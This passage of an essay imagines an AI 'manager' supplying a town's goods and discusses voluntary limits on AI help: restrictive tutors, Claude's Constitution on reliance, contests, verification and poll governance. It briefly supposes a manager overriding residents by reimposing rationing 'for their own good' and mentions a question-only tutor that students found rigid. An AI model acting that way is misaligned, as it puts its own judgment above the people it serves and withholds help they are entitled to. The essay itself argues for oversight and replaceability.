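There isn't much evidence on how well these modes work. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised study of more than 300 college students. Those offered study mode scored roughly 15 per cent higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary web searches without AI, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. No group used ChatGPT in its normal mode, so the gain may have come from access to an AI rather than from the limits on its help. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance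 and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with the tutor also participated much less in their courses online, which may explain the lower grades.

Students may resent a limit that someone else sets for them. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly gave 132 programming students one of four AI assistants, all instructed not to write the full solution. One assistant could see the student's code but was supposed to reply only with questions. Students rated it 3.5 out of 5 for helping them finish their tasks, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others, and one student called it "super rigid". Seven of its 30 users also used another chatbot, the highest share of any group, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

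TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* supports this kind of imposed limit. It may be right for teenagers, since adults already make many such decisions for them. For the carpenters, a more useful question is whether people who choose a restrictive assistant do better, or complain less, than people randomly assigned one, but none of these trials made that comparison.

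### What people would want on reflection

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which it uses to train its Claude family of AI models. The document says that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. The document also says that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

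The carpenters showed what they want by joining the club. But suppose that late one night a tired member asks the manager to finish her chair. Her considered wish was to make it herself, but now she wants it done. The manager can respect both wishes by finishing the chair but not certifying it as handmade, so she gets the chair without the badge.

A manager could also abuse the idea of what people would want on reflection. It might conclude that residents would, after enough thought, be grateful for a shortage of chairs, and bring back rationing for their own good. It would be safer to act only on wishes that residents have expressed. Askell and Carlsmith let Claude sometimes infer that dependence isn't in a person's interest. That seems reasonable in a conversation the person can leave, but riskier in a system that controls the town's entire furniture supply.

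The constitution generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules can't cover every case. The exception is when mistakes would be severe enough that people need predictable behaviour. An AI manager that supplied a whole town would often fall under that exception, so it should probably follow more fixed rules than a chatbot does.

### The case for and against chosen limits

A manager could help the carpenters by copying Old School RuneScape's ironman mode, in which players opt in, have proof of their status, are ranked separately and can leave. This would take the manager almost no effort. It would also give members proof that the others aren't secretly ordering chairs, which is hard for them to arrange themselves. Anyone who suspects the others of doing so has less reason not to order them too. Residents who like free chairs could still get them.

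One objection is that supporting a club can push people to join it, for example if the manager gives the club the best workshop and mentions the club whenever somebody orders a chair. The manager could reduce the pressure by offering the same help to any group that asked, including one devoted to doing nothing, and by waiting for people to ask about the club.

Pressure from neighbours is harder to deal with. Suppose ten families live on a street and one gives up AI tutors. A second follows because one family has, a third because two have, and so on until all ten have given them up. Only the first family wanted to do this regardless of what the others did. If the third had been willing to follow three families but not two, only two families would have given up tutors. Everyone agreed freely, but the result is weak evidence of how much the families dislike tutors. The manager could ask each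 family in private what it would prefer if nobody else ever found out, and then publish only the totals.

People can also get stuck in a club they joined willingly. After ten years, a carpenter's friends and reputation may all be there, and children who grew up in it never agreed to its rules. A delay before leaving may help someone through a moment of weakness. Ironman players wait seven days to leave, which is fine in a game, but nobody should have to wait that long for antibiotics. The manager could support almost any limit on chairs, as long as anyone who wants food, medicine or a home elsewhere can have it at once. It should not let parents refuse medicine for a child because their club does.

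### Proof and privacy

A badge for handmade work means little if many of the people wearing it cheated. Suppose 300 residents enter a carving contest that forbids help from AI. Ninety finish honestly, 21 falsely claim they did, and the rest give up, so 81 per cent of the 111 claims are true. If the judges catch 80 per cent of the false claims, they reject about 17 and miss about four. About 96 per cent of the remaining 94 claims are then true.

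To achieve this, the judges might have to film all 300 entrants at work to catch 17 cheats, or about 18 people for each cheat. They would also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the honest finishers, four or five people would lose a title they had earned. The share of true claims would still be about 95 per cent, so that figure would barely reflect the harm to them. Chess sites also risk wrongly penalising honest players.

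For a contest among friends, 81 per cent may be good enough, and cameras would probably spoil the evening. For a title the whole town takes seriously, filming may be fair if entrants agree to it beforehand and the judges delete the recordings soon afterwards. The town could also keep a separate list of finishers who weren't checked, so that people who care more about privacy could still take part.

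An AI manager might make the cameras unnecessary, because it would know whom it had helped. With an entrant's permission, it could confirm that it gave no help with a particular carving and reveal nothing else. This would work only if the manager was honest and people couldn't get help from another AI. The manager would also have to keep a record of everyone's requests, which threatens privacy even if nobody ever holds a contest.

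### Contests and their losers

A contest can give people things that free goods can't, such as a rival who helps them improve and clubmates who care how they do. Machines could spoil this by winning everything. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky argued that people should not have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior minds. Chess already has separate contests for people.

The drawback is that rivalry can use up any amount of time, as Hirsch's theory implies. If all the carvers practise hard, they will all carve better. That is worth having if they enjoy carving, but those who only wanted to win may gain nothing. A limit on effort can slow this race. In Pardus, for example, players get no extra action points for staying up all night. The town could require entrants to make their carvings in one weekend, although they could still practise beforehand. Stricter limits on practice would be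 hard to enforce and would hurt people who make up for modest talent with hard work.

Losing may also hurt more in a town without jobs. At present, someone who loses a contest can still gain standing by being good at their job. If contests became the main source of standing, a person who kept losing might have none. In the Electronic Arts game, players who had lost three times in a row were nearly twice as likely to stop playing for a week as those who had lost twice and then won. Moving to another town would be harder for a resident than switching games was for those players.

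More contests would help somewhat. Splitting the 1,000 residents into 40 clubs of 25, each with its own contest, would produce 40 winners instead of one. But people may care mainly about the contest that everyone watches, and although the manager can give them chairs, it can't make them admire the champion of a small club.

The manager has some control over what else depends on winning. Castronova imagined a law allowing the city that won the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, to tax the city that lost. The players would play just as before, but the game would matter far more. A manager should instead keep food, housing and political votes out of the prizes. Losing would still hurt, but it would not make anyone poor or powerless.

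### Who sets the rules

Residents would still disagree about which limits should bind everyone. Players of Old School RuneScape have voted on changes to the game since it opened in 2013, and for years a proposal needed 75 per cent of the vote. A threshold that high protects what people already have. According to Jagex's *Warding Poll Results* (2019), a proposed new skill won 66.4 per cent of about 125,000 votes, and the company dropped it.

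The same rule puts smaller groups of players at a disadvantage. Jagex's *The Poll System* (2017) called updates for these groups its main challenge. Jagex's *Polling PvP Updates* (2019) described concerns about "spite voting", in which players who fight monsters vote against rewards for those who fight other players. One answer is to let only the affected players vote. Old School RuneScape's *Old School Polls* records that 66.5 per cent in a February 2017 poll liked that idea for changes that affected nobody else.

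In 2014, Jagex promised in Old School RuneScape's *Old School Poll Survey* that any change to the poll system would need 75 per cent approval. In a 2017 poll, only 56.8 per cent voted to lower the approval threshold to 70 per cent. Jagex announced the reduction anyway in *Polling Changes* in October 2022, and a poll the following month used the new rule.

Jagex had sensible reasons for lowering the threshold. Fewer than 6 per cent of active members voted, so a quarter of the voters, or 1.5 per cent of members, could block a change. The new threshold raised that only to about 1.8 per cent. The company also admitted that polls had come to offer "an illusion of choice", because it had often designed the content before asking players. The Escapist's *Old School RuneScape persists in the face of modernity* (2025) reports that a new sailing skill passed in 2023 with 71.9 per cent of the vote, too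 little to pass under the old rule.

Jagex also decides what players can vote on. Old School RuneScape's *Polling charter* puts new ironman modes to a vote, but not prices or any changes the company considers necessary to keep the game fair. Voters need a paid membership, at least 25 hours of play and a total skill level of 300. Newcomers therefore cannot vote, even on changes that might determine whether they keep playing.

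A high threshold makes sense for a limit that binds everyone. If the town ever rationed chairs, the limit should need far more than a bare majority, and it should expire unless residents renewed it. A club that binds only its members should need only their consent and an independent check that it doesn't harm children or outsiders. A town-wide vote would let neighbours veto something that barely affects them.

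The manager should have no power to change the threshold, choose the voters or count the votes. When Jagex lowered its threshold, players who objected could stop paying. Residents who depended on the manager for food could not do that, so they would need people with the authority to overrule it and a way to replace it without going hungry.
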